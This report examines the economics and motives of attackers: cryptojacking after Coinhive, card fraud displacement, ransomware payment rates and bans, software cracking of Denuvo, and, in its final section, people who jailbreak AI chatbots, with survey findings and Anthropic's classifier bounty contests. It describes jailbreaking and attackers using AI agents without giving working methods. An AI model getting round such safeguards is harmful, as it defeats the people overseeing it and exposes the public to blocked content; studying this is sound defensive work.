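Cryptojacking means using someone else's computer to mine cryptocurrency, which involves doing calculations that a currency's network rewards with new coins. In September 2017 a service called Coinhive began offering code that made the computers of a website's visitors mine Monero, a cryptocurrency. Coinhive kept 30 percent of the proceeds. Some website owners added the code themselves, and hackers planted it on sites they had broken into. The hackers needed little skill and no money mule, but they earned a tiny sum from each visitor, and only while the page was open.

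Rüth, Zimmermann and colleagues (2018), in *Digging into Browser-Based Crypto Mining*, traced 1,293 Monero to Coinhive in June 2018. That was worth roughly $150,000, of which Coinhive's share would have been $45,000. By early 2019 Monero sold for around $50, so the same output would have been worth about $65,000 and Coinhive's share less than $20,000. Coinhive closed on 8 March 2019. It blamed a fall of more than 85 percent in Monero's price within a year and a change to Monero's software that had cut its computing power by more than half. Another such change was due on 9 March.

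In *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?* (2020), Varlioglu, Gonen and colleagues rechecked 2,770 websites that had mined in visitors' browsers before the closure and found that 99 percent had stopped. The rest ran eight different mining scripts, and a search for those scripts elsewhere found 632 sites. The true number was probably higher, because a search based on an old list misses new sites that use unfamiliar code. Even so, most hackers had evidently not replaced Coinhive's code when it stopped working. Rival services offered much the same thing but paid in the same depressed currency.

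Mining on hijacked servers had a better margin than browser mining, because a server can run continuously for weeks at its owner's expense. It also takes more skill than pasting code into a web page. The firewall vendor SonicWall recorded a 78 percent fall in cryptojacking attempts in the second half of 2019, but in 2023 it counted 1.06 billion, more than seven times as many as in 2022. These figures cover only SonicWall's customers, and one automated campaign can produce many attempts. The rebound still suggests that many of those who left browser mining were easy to replace once mining paid again.

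### Chip cards in Britain

A thief can copy the data on a card's magnetic stripe onto a blank card. A chip is much harder to copy because it produces a new code for each payment. British banks began introducing chip-and-PIN cards in 2003, and from February 2006 most shoppers had to enter the PIN to pay. The industry's official figures for fraud on British cards come from APACS, the payments trade body, and its successor, the UK Cards Association.

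| Losses on British cards (£ million) | 2004 | 2008 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, telephone and mail order | 151 | 328 | 221 |
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 170 | 36 |
| Cards lost, stolen or intercepted in the post | 187 | 64 | 61 |
| Identity theft | 37 | 47 | 23 |
| All card fraud | 505 | 610 | 341 |

Stolen cards were worth much less without the PIN, and losses in British shops fell from £219 million in 2004 to less than £100 million in 2008. But total counterfeiting increased over those years. Chip cards still carried a magnetic stripe, so thieves copied it and used the copies in countries where shops did not yet check the chip. Losses abroad rose from £93 million to £230 million.

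Fraudsters could also type a stolen card number into a website, which needed neither a chip nor a PIN. This close substitute took hardly any new skill, and losses from remote purchases more than doubled. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because online spending grew almost twelvefold between 2000 and 2008, from £3.5 billion to £41.2 billion. Remote fraud grew four and a half times over the same period.

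The substitutes then became less profitable too, as more countries adopted chips and banks and retailers improved their checks on online purchases. Displacement had wiped out the early savings, but by 2011 total losses were about a third lower than in 2004.

### The share of victims who pay

A ransomware gang breaks into an organisation's network, encrypts its files and demands payment for the key. Most gangs also steal data and threaten to publish it, and some now do this without encrypting anything. The gang's income depends on how many victims pay, and much of the evidence on this comes from Coveware, a company that victims hire to handle negotiations.

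An average of 77 percent of victims in Coveware's cases paid in 2019, 49 percent in 2021, 30 percent in 2024 and 24 percent in 2025, according to *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*, a review by Coveware's parent company, Veeam. The review's second-quarter issue (2026) reports a record low of 19 percent. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes a slight rise in the third quarter, well within the usual variation.

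| Coveware's cases | Share paying | Median payment | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 20% | $325,000 | $591,988 |
| January–March 2026 | 23% | about $300,000 | about $680,000 |
| April–June 2026 | 19% | $150,000 | $1,880,612 |
| July–September 2026 | just over 20% | $400,000 | $1,025,278 |

The payment figures for January to March are calculated from the changes Coveware reported a quarter later. A few very large payments can greatly change the average. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes much of the second-quarter jump in the average to law firms that paid to keep clients' records private, while the median halved.

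Ransomware victims have become better at recovering their files without the gang's help. *Ransomware Under Pressure*, a Google report (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026), cites figures from the security company Unit 42 showing that the share of victims who restored their files from backup rose from 11 percent in 2022 to 28 percent in 2023 and nearly half in 2024. Victims also have less reason to trust a promise to delete stolen data. When police broke into the LockBit gang's systems in February 2024, they found data that victims had paid to have erased.

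Surveys give much higher payment rates. Sophos (2026) found that 48 percent of victims whose data had been encrypted paid, about the same as its four-year average. It questioned 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries, all from organisations hit in the previous year. A survey by the security company Proofpoint put the global share at 54 percent, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026).

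The gap has several possible causes. Coveware normally advises its clients not to pay, and Veeam acknowledges that the cases are not a representative sample. The cases also include victims whose data was stolen but not encrypted, a group that Sophos's figure excludes. Only 15 percent of these victims paid in the second quarter of 2026. Some of the fall in Coveware's rate may therefore reflect a growing share of thefts without encryption, and willingness to pay among victims with encrypted files may have fallen less than the overall rate suggests.

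### What gangs earn in total

Chainalysis, which analyses cryptocurrency transactions, identifies ransomware gangs' digital wallets and adds up what they receive. This captures payments by victims who never hired a negotiator or answered a survey, but misses wallets not yet linked to a gang. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) puts payments in 2025 at $820 million, 8 percent less than the $892 million for 2024. But the first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, and Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million as it finds more wallets, so the fall may disappear.

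The median payment Chainalysis traced rose from $12,738 to $59,556, still far below the medians in Coveware's cases, probably because small victims seldom hire a negotiator. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports Chainalysis's estimates that 78.9 percent of victims paid in 2022, 72.2 percent in 2023, 63.8 percent in 2024 and 28.8 percent in 2025. Coveware's records contain no one-year drop that large. Chainalysis appears to compare the payments it finds with the victims gangs claim, so a surge in claims would lower its estimate even if victims were just as willing to pay.

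### More attacks, or more names on a list

Claimed ransomware victims rose by 50 percent in 2025 and have continued to rise. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026. For the same quarter, the research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*), and the security company GuidePoint counted 2,760, up 75 percent from a year earlier (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*).

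GuidePoint counts the victims named on leak sites, where gangs publish stolen data. Sadayappan and colleagues point out that gangs typically post only victims who refuse to negotiate or pay, and that some gangs invent victims or repost old ones. A falling payment rate therefore lengthens the list even when the number of attacks stays the same. If gangs attack 1,000 organisations and post all those that don't pay, the list has 700 names when 30 percent pay and 760 when 24 percent pay, an increase of about 9 percent. At Coveware's payment rates, this effect would explain only a small part of the 50 percent rise in 2025.

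A fall in the share of victims who pay could explain more of the rise GuidePoint recorded. Nine of GuidePoint's 18 negotiation clients paid in the third quarter of 2025, compared with about six of 29 a year later. If those rates held for all victims, the list of those who hadn't paid would have grown by almost 60 percent with no increase in attacks. But these few dozen cases, chosen partly because they were severe, are weak evidence about other victims.

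Attacks probably did increase, and the break-even condition may explain why. If p, here the chance that a victim pays, falls, an attack can still break even if payments rise or costs fall enough. Many gangs buy entry to a network from an access broker, a hacker who breaks in and sells access to others. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that the average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. At the 2023 price and the 2024 median payment, a gang needed about 11 percent of victims to pay to recover the cost of access alone. At the 2026 price and the 2025 median payment, it needs less than 1 percent.

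The cheapest access is often of little use, and gangs have other expenses, including labour. Labour may be getting cheaper too. GuidePoint warns that AI agents now carry out parts of intrusions, so small organisations can no longer rely on not being worth a human attacker's time. Hinton describes one attacker who used hundreds of agents against print-management servers and reached 395 organisations in 48 countries. The attacker compromised at least 11 of them within 26 seconds.

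New gangs can keep arriving after the average attack has become less profitable, because a newcomer compares the reduced income with its own alternatives, not with what an established gang earned three years earlier. By Chainalysis's figures, gangs took 8 percent less money while claimed victims rose 50 percent, which works out to 39 percent less per claimed victim. Yet GuidePoint counted 112 active groups in the third quarter of 2026, up from 76 a year before. Total income can therefore stay roughly flat while more groups share it and harm more people.

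### One gang's shrinking returns

CL0P, a gang that steals data through flaws in widely used business software, kept attacking even as the share of victims who paid fell sharply. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that nearly 25 percent of more than 100 victims paid in the gang's first campaign of this kind, in 2021. The exploit reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and the gang probably earned tens of millions. In March 2023 it hit another 100 to 150 organisations, and close to 20 percent paid.

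The gang's next campaign, later in 2023, affected between 2,000 and 3,000 organisations through a file-transfer program called MOVEit. Only about 2.5 percent paid, but that would still be 50 to 75 victims, more than in either earlier campaign. The falling payment rate alone need not have discouraged the gang.

CL0P's returns fell from its 2024 campaign onward. Coveware recorded no payments from that campaign's several hundred victims, and very few victims of the 2025 campaign responded to the gang, though it had stolen sensitive data. CL0P still launched another campaign in 2026. By late September it had named about 71 victims, and GuidePoint had confirmed no payments. Coveware's estimates come only from cases it handled, so other victims may have paid quietly. The gang may also still think an exploit is worth buying for the chance of one or two large payments.

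### Smaller victims and richer victims

Some gangs looking for a better margin have moved to smaller victims, and others to larger ones. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a split between cheap, high-volume attacks on medium-sized firms and expensive, targeted attacks on large ones. Akira, which makes the first kind of attack, demanded less but got paid more often than average. Sadayappan and colleagues also found that gangs were naming more organisations with fewer than 200 employees on their leak sites. In leaked messages from 2024, a member of the Basta gang suggested that small companies would be more productive targets.

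Silent Ransom Group went after richer victims. It phoned staff at prominent law firms while posing as technical support, and sometimes sent people to the offices to copy files. This is slower and riskier than a mass campaign, but a law firm may pay millions to protect its clients' secrets. Other gangs may have made the same choice, although the higher median payment in Chainalysis's data does not prove it. The median would also rise if small victims stopped paying first, even if gangs attacked the same organisations as before.

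Data theft is the closest substitute for encryption, because a gang that can do one can usually do the other. Google's investigators suspected data theft in 77 percent of the ransomware intrusions they handled in 2025, up from 57 percent in 2024. In February 2026 Coveware expected gangs to resume encrypting because victims of theft so rarely paid. By October it described a decisive shift towards theft alone, though it still thought some gangs might return to encryption. Victims pay less often when data is only stolen, but skipping encryption saves enough work that gangs can tolerate more refusals.

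So ransomware gangs have had several substitutes that use their existing skills, while the people who pasted Coinhive's code into websites had few. Only some card fraudsters would have needed new skills to move online. The test also explains why it matters whether a defence affects every close substitute at once, as the change in Monero's price did for browser miners.

### Banning ransom payments

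A government can try to lower p directly by forbidding victims to pay, since an individual victim often has good reason to pay even though the money encourages further attacks. In 2023 one large casino company reportedly paid $15 million, while another refused and lost an estimated $100 million. Coveware's Ray Umerley warns that the two attacks were too different for a fair comparison, but executives still cite them when deciding whether to pay.

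North Carolina's ban on ransom payments covers the whole public sector, including schools and the state university. Florida's ban excludes educational institutions, but the state requires agencies and local governments to report attacks within 12 hours. A North Carolina official argues in The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* that the law gives attackers less reason to target the state's public bodies. Another told Government Technology that ruling out negotiations lets victims concentrate on recovery.

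The same article reports that researchers who study hackers doubt such laws will reduce attacks. Under a state ban, a gang can still use the same tools against a private company or a council in the next state. StateScoop quotes a warning about a possible increase in attacks on organisations that can still pay. Jen Ellis co-chairs the Ransomware Task Force, an expert group that advised the US government. In Government Technology's *Banning Ransomware Payments Brings New Challenges*, she says standalone state bans are unlikely to have much effect. The task force wanted to discourage payments but could not agree on a ban.

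These are mostly predictions, and rising attacks nationwide would make a simple before-and-after comparison in either state hard to interpret. The effect also depends on whether gangs believe a victim is allowed to pay. Those that attack thousands of organisations at once may not check until they have broken in, and by then publishing or selling the stolen data takes little effort.

Britain plans a larger test. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world* (2026) announced on 3 December that schools, councils and hospitals would no longer be allowed to pay ransoms. Martin's *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (2026) reports that the ban also covers operators of critical infrastructure and that the government still has to put it into law. Most private companies will remain free to pay. An earlier proposal would have required victims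 to get a licence before paying, but now they will only have to disclose payments afterwards.

The public sector could be a good place to start a ban on ransom payments, if public bodies comply, because they pay unusually often. In Sophos's survey, 72 percent of state and local government organisations hit by ransomware paid, more than in any other sector. The high rate also suggests that many had no acceptable way to recover without paying, and a ban would not provide one.

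Britain's medium and large organisations will have to report attacks within 72 hours and again after 28 days. Those reports could include victims who never appear on a leak site or hire a negotiator, but they will not cover the small organisations that gangs increasingly attack.

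## Software crackers and the pull of a hard challenge

Removing the copy protection from a commercial game can take weeks of skilled work, and most of the people who compete to do it give the result away. They earn nothing from cracking, so they cannot be deterred by cutting their income from it. They do it for the pleasure of solving a puzzle and the admiration of other crackers. Tougher protection could increase both, so a company that makes its games harder to crack might attract more crackers.

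### Races, credits and faulty releases

The cracking scene, which its members call the warez scene, consists of organised groups that compete to crack and release copy-protected software. Chandra's *Order in the Warez Scene* traces it to the early 1980s and describes a strict division of labour. Suppliers obtain the program, sometimes from an insider at a shop or software company before it goes on sale. Crackers remove the copy protection, testers check that the program still runs, and packers shrink it for distribution. Couriers then pass it between private servers, although automated scripts now do much of this work.

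The first group to release a crack gets the credit. A group that comes second loses standing for releasing a "dupe" (duplicate), even if it did not know about the first release. Cracking a program on the day it goes on sale earns extra respect, and independent ranking boards award points for the number and quality of each group's releases.

Every release comes with a small text file that names the group, boasts about its work and greets the rivals it respects. These files play the same role as the animated title screens that crackers added to games in the 1980s. *Crack Intros* (Reunanen, Wasiak and Botz, 2015) found that groups used the screens to raise their social status, and that the scene despised anyone who put their own screen on someone else's crack. One crackers' magazine mocked a group that had done this and broken the game in the process.

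Racing tempts groups to release cracks that don't work, so rivals check them. A server can "nuke" a faulty release, or mark it as bad, and another group can release a "proper" version if it explains what was wrong with the first. In November 2006 a group called iRRM replaced RiTUEL's crack of a winter sports game, saying it crashed as soon as the player had set it up. RiTUEL replied in the text file of its next release that the crack was fine. Six days later, in the text file for a lawnmower racing game, iRRM accused RiTUEL of taking a crack from a third group.

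More serious offences can lead to a ban. In July 1996 five leading groups formed the Standards of Piracy Association, published rules for PC games and banned a group called ROR for releasing nothing but fakes and unfinished versions. ROR changed its name to REFLUX, and one of the five announced the new name in its own files. Later councils let smaller groups vote on the rules. In 2007 a group called TNT published 178 files as evidence that another group, Unleashed, was stealing releases. Unleashed kept working, but other groups stopped greeting it in their files.

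This system lets people earn a reputation without being paid. Only one group can be first, its rivals have tested the work, and the text file carries its name wherever the program goes. Selling cracks breaks one of the scene's strongest norms. Eve (2021) notes in *warez* that prestige also gets members into better private servers, which hold more films, games and music than anyone could use in a lifetime. He thinks members care much less about the files than about the status that access to them represents.

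### Challenge or applause

Researchers disagree about whether crackers are motivated mainly by the challenge or by reputation. For *What Motivates Software Crackers?*, Cruise and Goode (2004) surveyed crackers online and found that the challenge of removing the protection was their strongest motive. The crackers found the company of others rewarding but not essential, and higher status was a by-product. Cruise and Goode later interviewed eight crackers to check the survey and again found that challenge was the strongest motive.

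Chandra found that reputation within the scene was the main motive. The thrill of cracking was a second motive, and groups also professed a love of software. The analysis covered 4,412 passages from the release files of groups that cracked PC games and 2,152 notices that groups wrote to one another, all from a collection dating from 1989 to 2010. Chandra quotes a former member of the group DrinkOrDie, who said it was "all about stature". Eve sees no single motive but regards prestige and status as especially important. *Wars Of The Warez*, a thesis based on observing crackers online, gives weight to competition, problem solving and the scene's artistic side.

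The researchers' methods could explain much of the disagreement. Crackers write release files to claim credit in front of rivals, so the files will dwell on reputation whatever the writers feel. Someone who cracks programs alone for pleasure may never write one. Surveys probably understate the importance of reputation, because people don't like to admit that they want recognition. Nobody in the survey of hackers at two conventions in 2000 admitted to hacking for fame, and the scene's own advice is to boast less and be judged by the work.

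The studies also covered different people, as Cruise and Goode questioned crackers, whereas Chandra studied whole groups. These included suppliers and packers, who don't break copy protection and so must take part for some other reason. Chandra had observed the scene for nearly nine years but coded the passages alone, so no second reader checked the conclusion that reputation mattered most.

The two motives are hard to separate because a harder target offers both a better puzzle and more respect. Reunanen and colleagues describe how software companies began hiding their protection deep in a game's code in the mid-1980s, and cracking a game from a major company became an achievement that other crackers respected. Groups that put their names on other people's cracks clearly wanted recognition without the puzzle. Someone who wanted only the puzzle might never release anything, and researchers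 would then have no way of finding them.

### Few people could crack Denuvo

Chandra reports that every new protection scheme sent groups into a frenzy to be the first to break it. But release files are a poor guide to how many people a hard scheme attracts, because groups that give up usually don't publish one.

Denuvo is a better test because it resisted crackers for so long. Game publishers build this software, sold by an Austrian company also called Denuvo, into their games to stop people tampering with the code. It first appeared in 2014, in the football game FIFA 15. The technology site tbreak reports that for nearly a decade only a few groups managed to crack individual games. By the summer of 2026, pirates who wanted Denuvo completely removed were relying almost entirely on one person, known as voices38, according to InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026).

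The shortage of Denuvo cracks may mean that the protection deterred people, or that many people tried and failed. Suppose 50 people try to crack an ordinary protection scheme and ten succeed, while a much harder scheme attracts 100 people and only two succeed. The harder scheme produces fewer successful crackers even though twice as many people attempt it. Nobody has counted the failed attempts on Denuvo, so the shortage of cracks can't show whether people lost interest or lacked the skill.

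Harder protection may make cracking more attractive to the few groups that can still do it. If ten equally good groups race to crack a game, each can expect to win one race in ten. If tougher protection stops eight of them, the other two would each win about half the time, and winning would probably bring more recognition. The extra work might still deter them. In the invented example at the start, forty more hours of work made the cracker quit unless the recognition doubled.

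### When cracking became easier

In late 2025 DenuvOwO and another group, MKDev, found a way to bypass Denuvo by leaving it in a game but feeding its checks false answers. This is easier than a full crack, which removes the checks. Pirates were soon releasing bypassed games on the day they went on sale. At one point in 2026, every single-player game with Denuvo had been cracked or bypassed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected*.

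The number of games released without working protection shot up after an easy way to bypass Denuvo appeared, which suggests that difficulty was not the main attraction. The challenge may well have motivated the people who invented the bypass, but applying it to dozens more games was easier, and probably appealed to people because it won players' gratitude or defeated an unpopular company. The surge also shows that Denuvo had been holding back people who still wanted to break it. It can't show whether they lacked the skill or had decided the work was not worth it, because the bypass removed both obstacles.

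Voices38 continued to produce full cracks after the bypass had made them less necessary. The motive could be pride in doing the job properly, but there was also demand for full cracks. Players who use a bypass have to turn off some of Windows' security features and trust pirates with deep access to their computers, whereas a full crack requires neither. Demand is a less convincing explanation for targets such as FIFA 20 and PES 2020, football games that newer editions had long since replaced. Both are among the 26 games in a lawsuit that Denuvo later filed against voices38.

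Practice seems to have made full cracks easier too. Voices38 took about a month to crack Pragmata, a 2026 game, and cracked LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight soon after it went on sale. In early September, after a 21-day break, voices38 released five cracks at once. Sobiraj (2026), in *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich*, took this as a sign that the cracker's tools had become highly effective. Most of the games were old, including Mortal Kombat 1, which had been on sale since 2023. As with the exploits that Allodi and colleagues studied, much of the effort seems to go into building the first working tool, which later attacks can reuse.

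### What a few weeks' delay is worth

Copy protection that deters nobody can still benefit publishers if it holds long enough. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. The games came out between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. Volckmann estimated sales from user reviews and player numbers. A crack in the first week cost a game about 20 percent of its revenue, and a crack after six weeks about 5 percent, as Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports. A crack after twelve weeks made practically no difference, according to heise online's *Games*.

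For a game that would otherwise earn $50 million, a crack in the first week would cost the publisher $10 million, and a crack after six weeks would cost $2.5 million. Delaying the crack until then is therefore worth $7.5 million to the publisher. A cracker who loves the challenge but takes three months to crack the game does almost no financial harm.

HotHardware's *DRM War Escalates As Hackers Crack Denuvo* reports that the bypass cut that delay from weeks to hours for some games. The loss may be smaller than Volckmann's 20 percent, because his data ended before the bypass existed and some players won't accept the security risk. Denuvo and the publisher 2K Games reportedly responded by making several games check in with Denuvo's servers every 14 days. The bypass can't imitate the server's reply, though a full crack could remove the check. This defence may also lock out paying customers when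 they travel or when the servers fail.

### Raids, and the releases that followed

Police have also tried to deter the scene with punishment. On 11 December 2001, investigators in Operation Buccaneer carried out 70 searches in six countries. Customs agents seized 129 computers, and FBI agents in a parallel operation had infiltrated several groups, according to eWeek. Over the next two years, American and British courts convicted about 23 people.

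In *FBI raids cripple software pirates*, Lemos (2001) quoted a programmer with four years in the scene who said that every part of it was "at a standstill". But groups were keeping a running record of who was disbanding temporarily and who would carry on with extra precautions. On 16 December, five days after the raids, a group called VISPER released a game with the message "We're Back", so at least one group had returned, although Lemos was still hearing about a standstill three days later.

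Another round of raids in June 2005 led to four arrests and broke up at least eight major distribution networks, according to *DOJ Hits Warez Networks* (Mark, 2005). Chandra maintains that such operations have not affected the number of releases, citing a comparison of trends before and after police action in *Police Operations 3.0* (Décary-Hétu, 2014).

Police raids in August 2020 sharply reduced pirate releases, but the effect soon faded. The raids took place in several countries and targeted SPARKS, a group that released mainly films and television. TorrentFreak's *Scene Bust Triggered Historic Drop in Pirate Releases* (2020) counted 1,944 new releases across the scene on the Wednesday before the raids and 168 a week later. No new games appeared for several days. Prosecutors had charged only three people, so most of those who stopped must have done so out of caution or because they had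 lost the servers they used.

In the first full week after the raids, releases were down from 12,776 to 3,680. By January 2021 they had recovered to 11,759 a week, according to TorrentFreak's *‘Pirate’ Releases Recover From Historic Drop Caused By Scene Busts* (2021). Some groups had disappeared, but others made up nearly all of the loss. Film and television releases were probably easier to replace than Denuvo cracks would be, because far more people can copy a television episode than can crack a heavily protected game.

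Eve blames law enforcement's poor record on its misunderstanding of what scene members want. He points out that seizing archives of old releases can raise the prestige of anyone who still has copies. He suggests making the scene boring or uncool, though he concedes this may be impossible.

### The price of being known

A cracker who wants applause needs a recognizable name, which gives investigators something to trace. Scene groups limit this risk by closing their channels to outsiders and asking members to keep a low profile. Voices38 took a bigger risk by announcing cracks publicly on Reddit. Denuvo had previously sued the founder of a group called REVOLT. A reader commenting on *Thinking Outside the DRM*, a report about that case, thought the founder had cared more about attention than about his own safety.

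On 14 September 2026 Denuvo sued the cracker voices38 in a federal court in California without knowing who they were. American law allows anyone harmed by the removal of a digital lock to sue, even if they don't own the rights to the game. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that the complaint lists a Reddit account, a Discord account and seven Steam accounts. The Steam accounts could be the most useful for identifying voices38, since a cracker has to obtain each game before cracking it and purchases leave payment details.

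Voices38 replied on Reddit: "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal." Someone with a reputation to protect would say that, so it may not show how worried voices38 was. Van der Sar mentions two of the latest cracks, Persona 3 Reload and Star Wars Outlaws, which were missing from Denuvo's list. Voices38 had released both before Denuvo went to court, so they are not evidence of defiance.

DenuvOwO, by contrast, announced that it was closing two weeks after the lawsuit began, as Sobiraj (2026) reported in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*. A member gave legal action as a concern, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). Denuvo's complaint also covers ten unnamed people, so the group had some reason to worry. The timing suggests that, before anyone had won a case,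 the threat of punishment stopped people who had kept working through every technical improvement to Denuvo. Nobody can yet tell whether the members have quit or will come back under another name, as ROR did.

Burnout is harder to document. Chandra cites earlier research that found most scene groups are short-lived, but a group can break up because its members get tired, frightened or bored, or because they fall out. Crackers who quit can also return. In September 2026, a cracker called 0xZeOn came back and cracked Far Cry 5, so pirates no longer depended on voices38 alone for such work.

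Because so few people can fully crack new games, identifying one of them could do more to stop full cracks than dozens of raids do to stop film copying. Wilson reports in *Denuvo seeks to unmask ‘voices38’ in ongoing DRM‑cracking lawsuit* that Denuvo is now trying to identify voices38. Even if Denuvo succeeds, games will still be vulnerable to the bypass, because MKDev helped develop it and knows how it works.

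## Hobbyists, jailbreakers and what diverts the curious

Hardly anyone can crack a new Denuvo game, but people can try to jailbreak a chatbot by typing ordinary language instead of code, and they can tell whether it worked by reading the reply. Jailbreaking therefore attracts many people who would never have joined a cracking group. Most jailbreakers whom researchers have reached say they wanted to amuse themselves, get an answer or see what the model would do.

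### Why people jailbreak chatbots

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a summer 2024 survey of 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. About 28 percent had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused to, or roughly two-thirds of those who had ever been refused. Of those who tried, 129 were exploring the chatbot's abilities and limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted particular information, with some giving more than one reason. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene in it, and another was sure that the chatbot had misread a harmless request. Someone planning a crime could also say they wanted information, and the answers don't separate such people from those with harmless aims.

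*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews from December 2022 and January 2023 with 28 people who had been attacking language models, most of them in their own time. Curiosity and fun were the most common motives. One interviewee said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Several treated jailbreaking as a game with a silly or shocking goal, such as getting a model to recommend cannibalism or explain how to raise the dead. One dared friends and family to play.

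Many were also worried about what the models might do. One wanted to prove that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, could not keep its models under control against a clever opponent. Some did this work for a living, and one hoped to be hired for it. Many enjoyed the attention on social media, where one person's post had reached about 100,000 people.

The interviews cannot show how common these motives are among jailbreakers. Inie and colleagues started with the people who posted most about their attempts and asked them to suggest others, so they reached a small circle of people who were happy to be seen. A fraudster with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep quiet about it. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime, and they define the activity they studied as non-malicious, which excludes malicious attackers. The interviews also took place within about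 two months of ChatGPT's release, long before today's safeguards. A jailbreak could now take weeks, and someone who enjoyed spending an evening on one might not enjoy that.

### How hard they try

Most of the non-professionals interviewed said one attack took between 15 minutes and an afternoon. Some occasionally spent a day on one if they planned to write about it. One described a "trance state of trial and error" and spending an hour or two on something they had never meant to try.

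Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for signs of effort in what people typed to chatbots. They gathered 2.2 million conversations, some from events at hacking conventions, and analysed about 104,000. On measures such as length, vocabulary and predictability, users' messages in jailbreak attempts barely differed from those in ordinary conversations. The largest difference was in length, where a message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than one from an ordinary conversation about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

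These results depend heavily on what counts as a jailbreak. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as an attempt if software rated the user's words as toxic, whatever the user was trying to do. This includes users who swear at a chatbot but not those who politely hide a dangerous request inside a story, so it is likely to miss the most careful attempts. The method also measures only the text, so a short message that took an afternoon of failures to find looks effortless.

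In one collection that covered a long enough period to show change, users' messages became no more complex over time, although the chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues conclude that people are stuck at a certain level of sophistication, perhaps because of the limits of human ingenuity. Many users may instead have lost interest after a few refusals, before trying anything more elaborate.

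### When a harder puzzle is a better one

A hobbyist's effort counts towards both C and E, because the hours spent on a puzzle are also hours of enjoyment, while a thief's effort counts only towards C. The invented hobbyist at the start of the report got $400 of enjoyment from 20 hours' work, or $20 an hour, and valued the time at $10 an hour. The example assumed that 40 extra hours would add no enjoyment, so the hobbyist quit.

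Suppose instead that the extra hours are as absorbing as the first twenty. E then rises by $800 and C by only $400, so the tougher protection triples the hobbyist's net gain, from $200 to $600. If the extra hours are worth only $5 each, E rises by $200 while C still rises by $400, so the net gain falls to zero and the hobbyist finds something else to do.

A hobbyist doesn't have to work any of this out beforehand. Someone who attacks for fun enjoys the work itself and can stop when it gets boring, whereas a thief who stops halfway gets nothing. Hobbyists keep going while they expect the next hour to be interesting, and repeated failure with no sign of progress can convince them it won't be. Added difficulty should therefore attract curious people up to a point, then quickly drive them away. Nobody seems to have measured where that point lies for AI models.

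Updating a model can discourage some jailbreakers and encourage others. Inie and colleagues describe jailbreaks as fragile, since they may stop working when the developer changes the model. Finding a replacement is a chore for people who just want to use a jailbreak, but a new puzzle for those who enjoy the search.

### Paying people to attack

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw to the company responsible instead of exploiting it. It raises A, the value of the attacker's next best option, and can do so cheaply for hobbyists because it offers the same puzzle without the legal risk. An authorised contest would give the invented hobbyist $400 of enjoyment for $200 of time. A 1 percent chance of winning $10,000 would add $100, for a net gain of $300, more than the $200 from an unauthorised attack.

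The fraudster does not enjoy the contest and gives up time worth $600. To beat the $500 from fraud, the fraudster would need a prize of more than $110,000 at the same odds. The militant would need more than $1.5 million.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run several contests to test its constitutional classifiers, which are filters it trained to block help with subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

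The goal of the first contest was a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it over two months. That is at least 16 hours each on average, much longer than most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed would spend on an attack. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison notes that the reward was up to $15,000 and nobody won it.

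Anthropic then opened a test to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. It had eight levels, with $10,000 for the first person to pass them all using different jailbreaks and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal one. *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, published by HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams shared $55,000, and one had found a universal jailbreak. The prize money averages about $160 per participant, for nearly 900 interactions each. Most participants can't have been doing it for a reliable income, although a small chance of $20,000 may have attracted some.

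The turnout shows that plenty of people will accept an invitation to attack, but not how many would otherwise have attacked a model without permission or published what they found for others to use. Some participants were probably professional testers who would never have done either.

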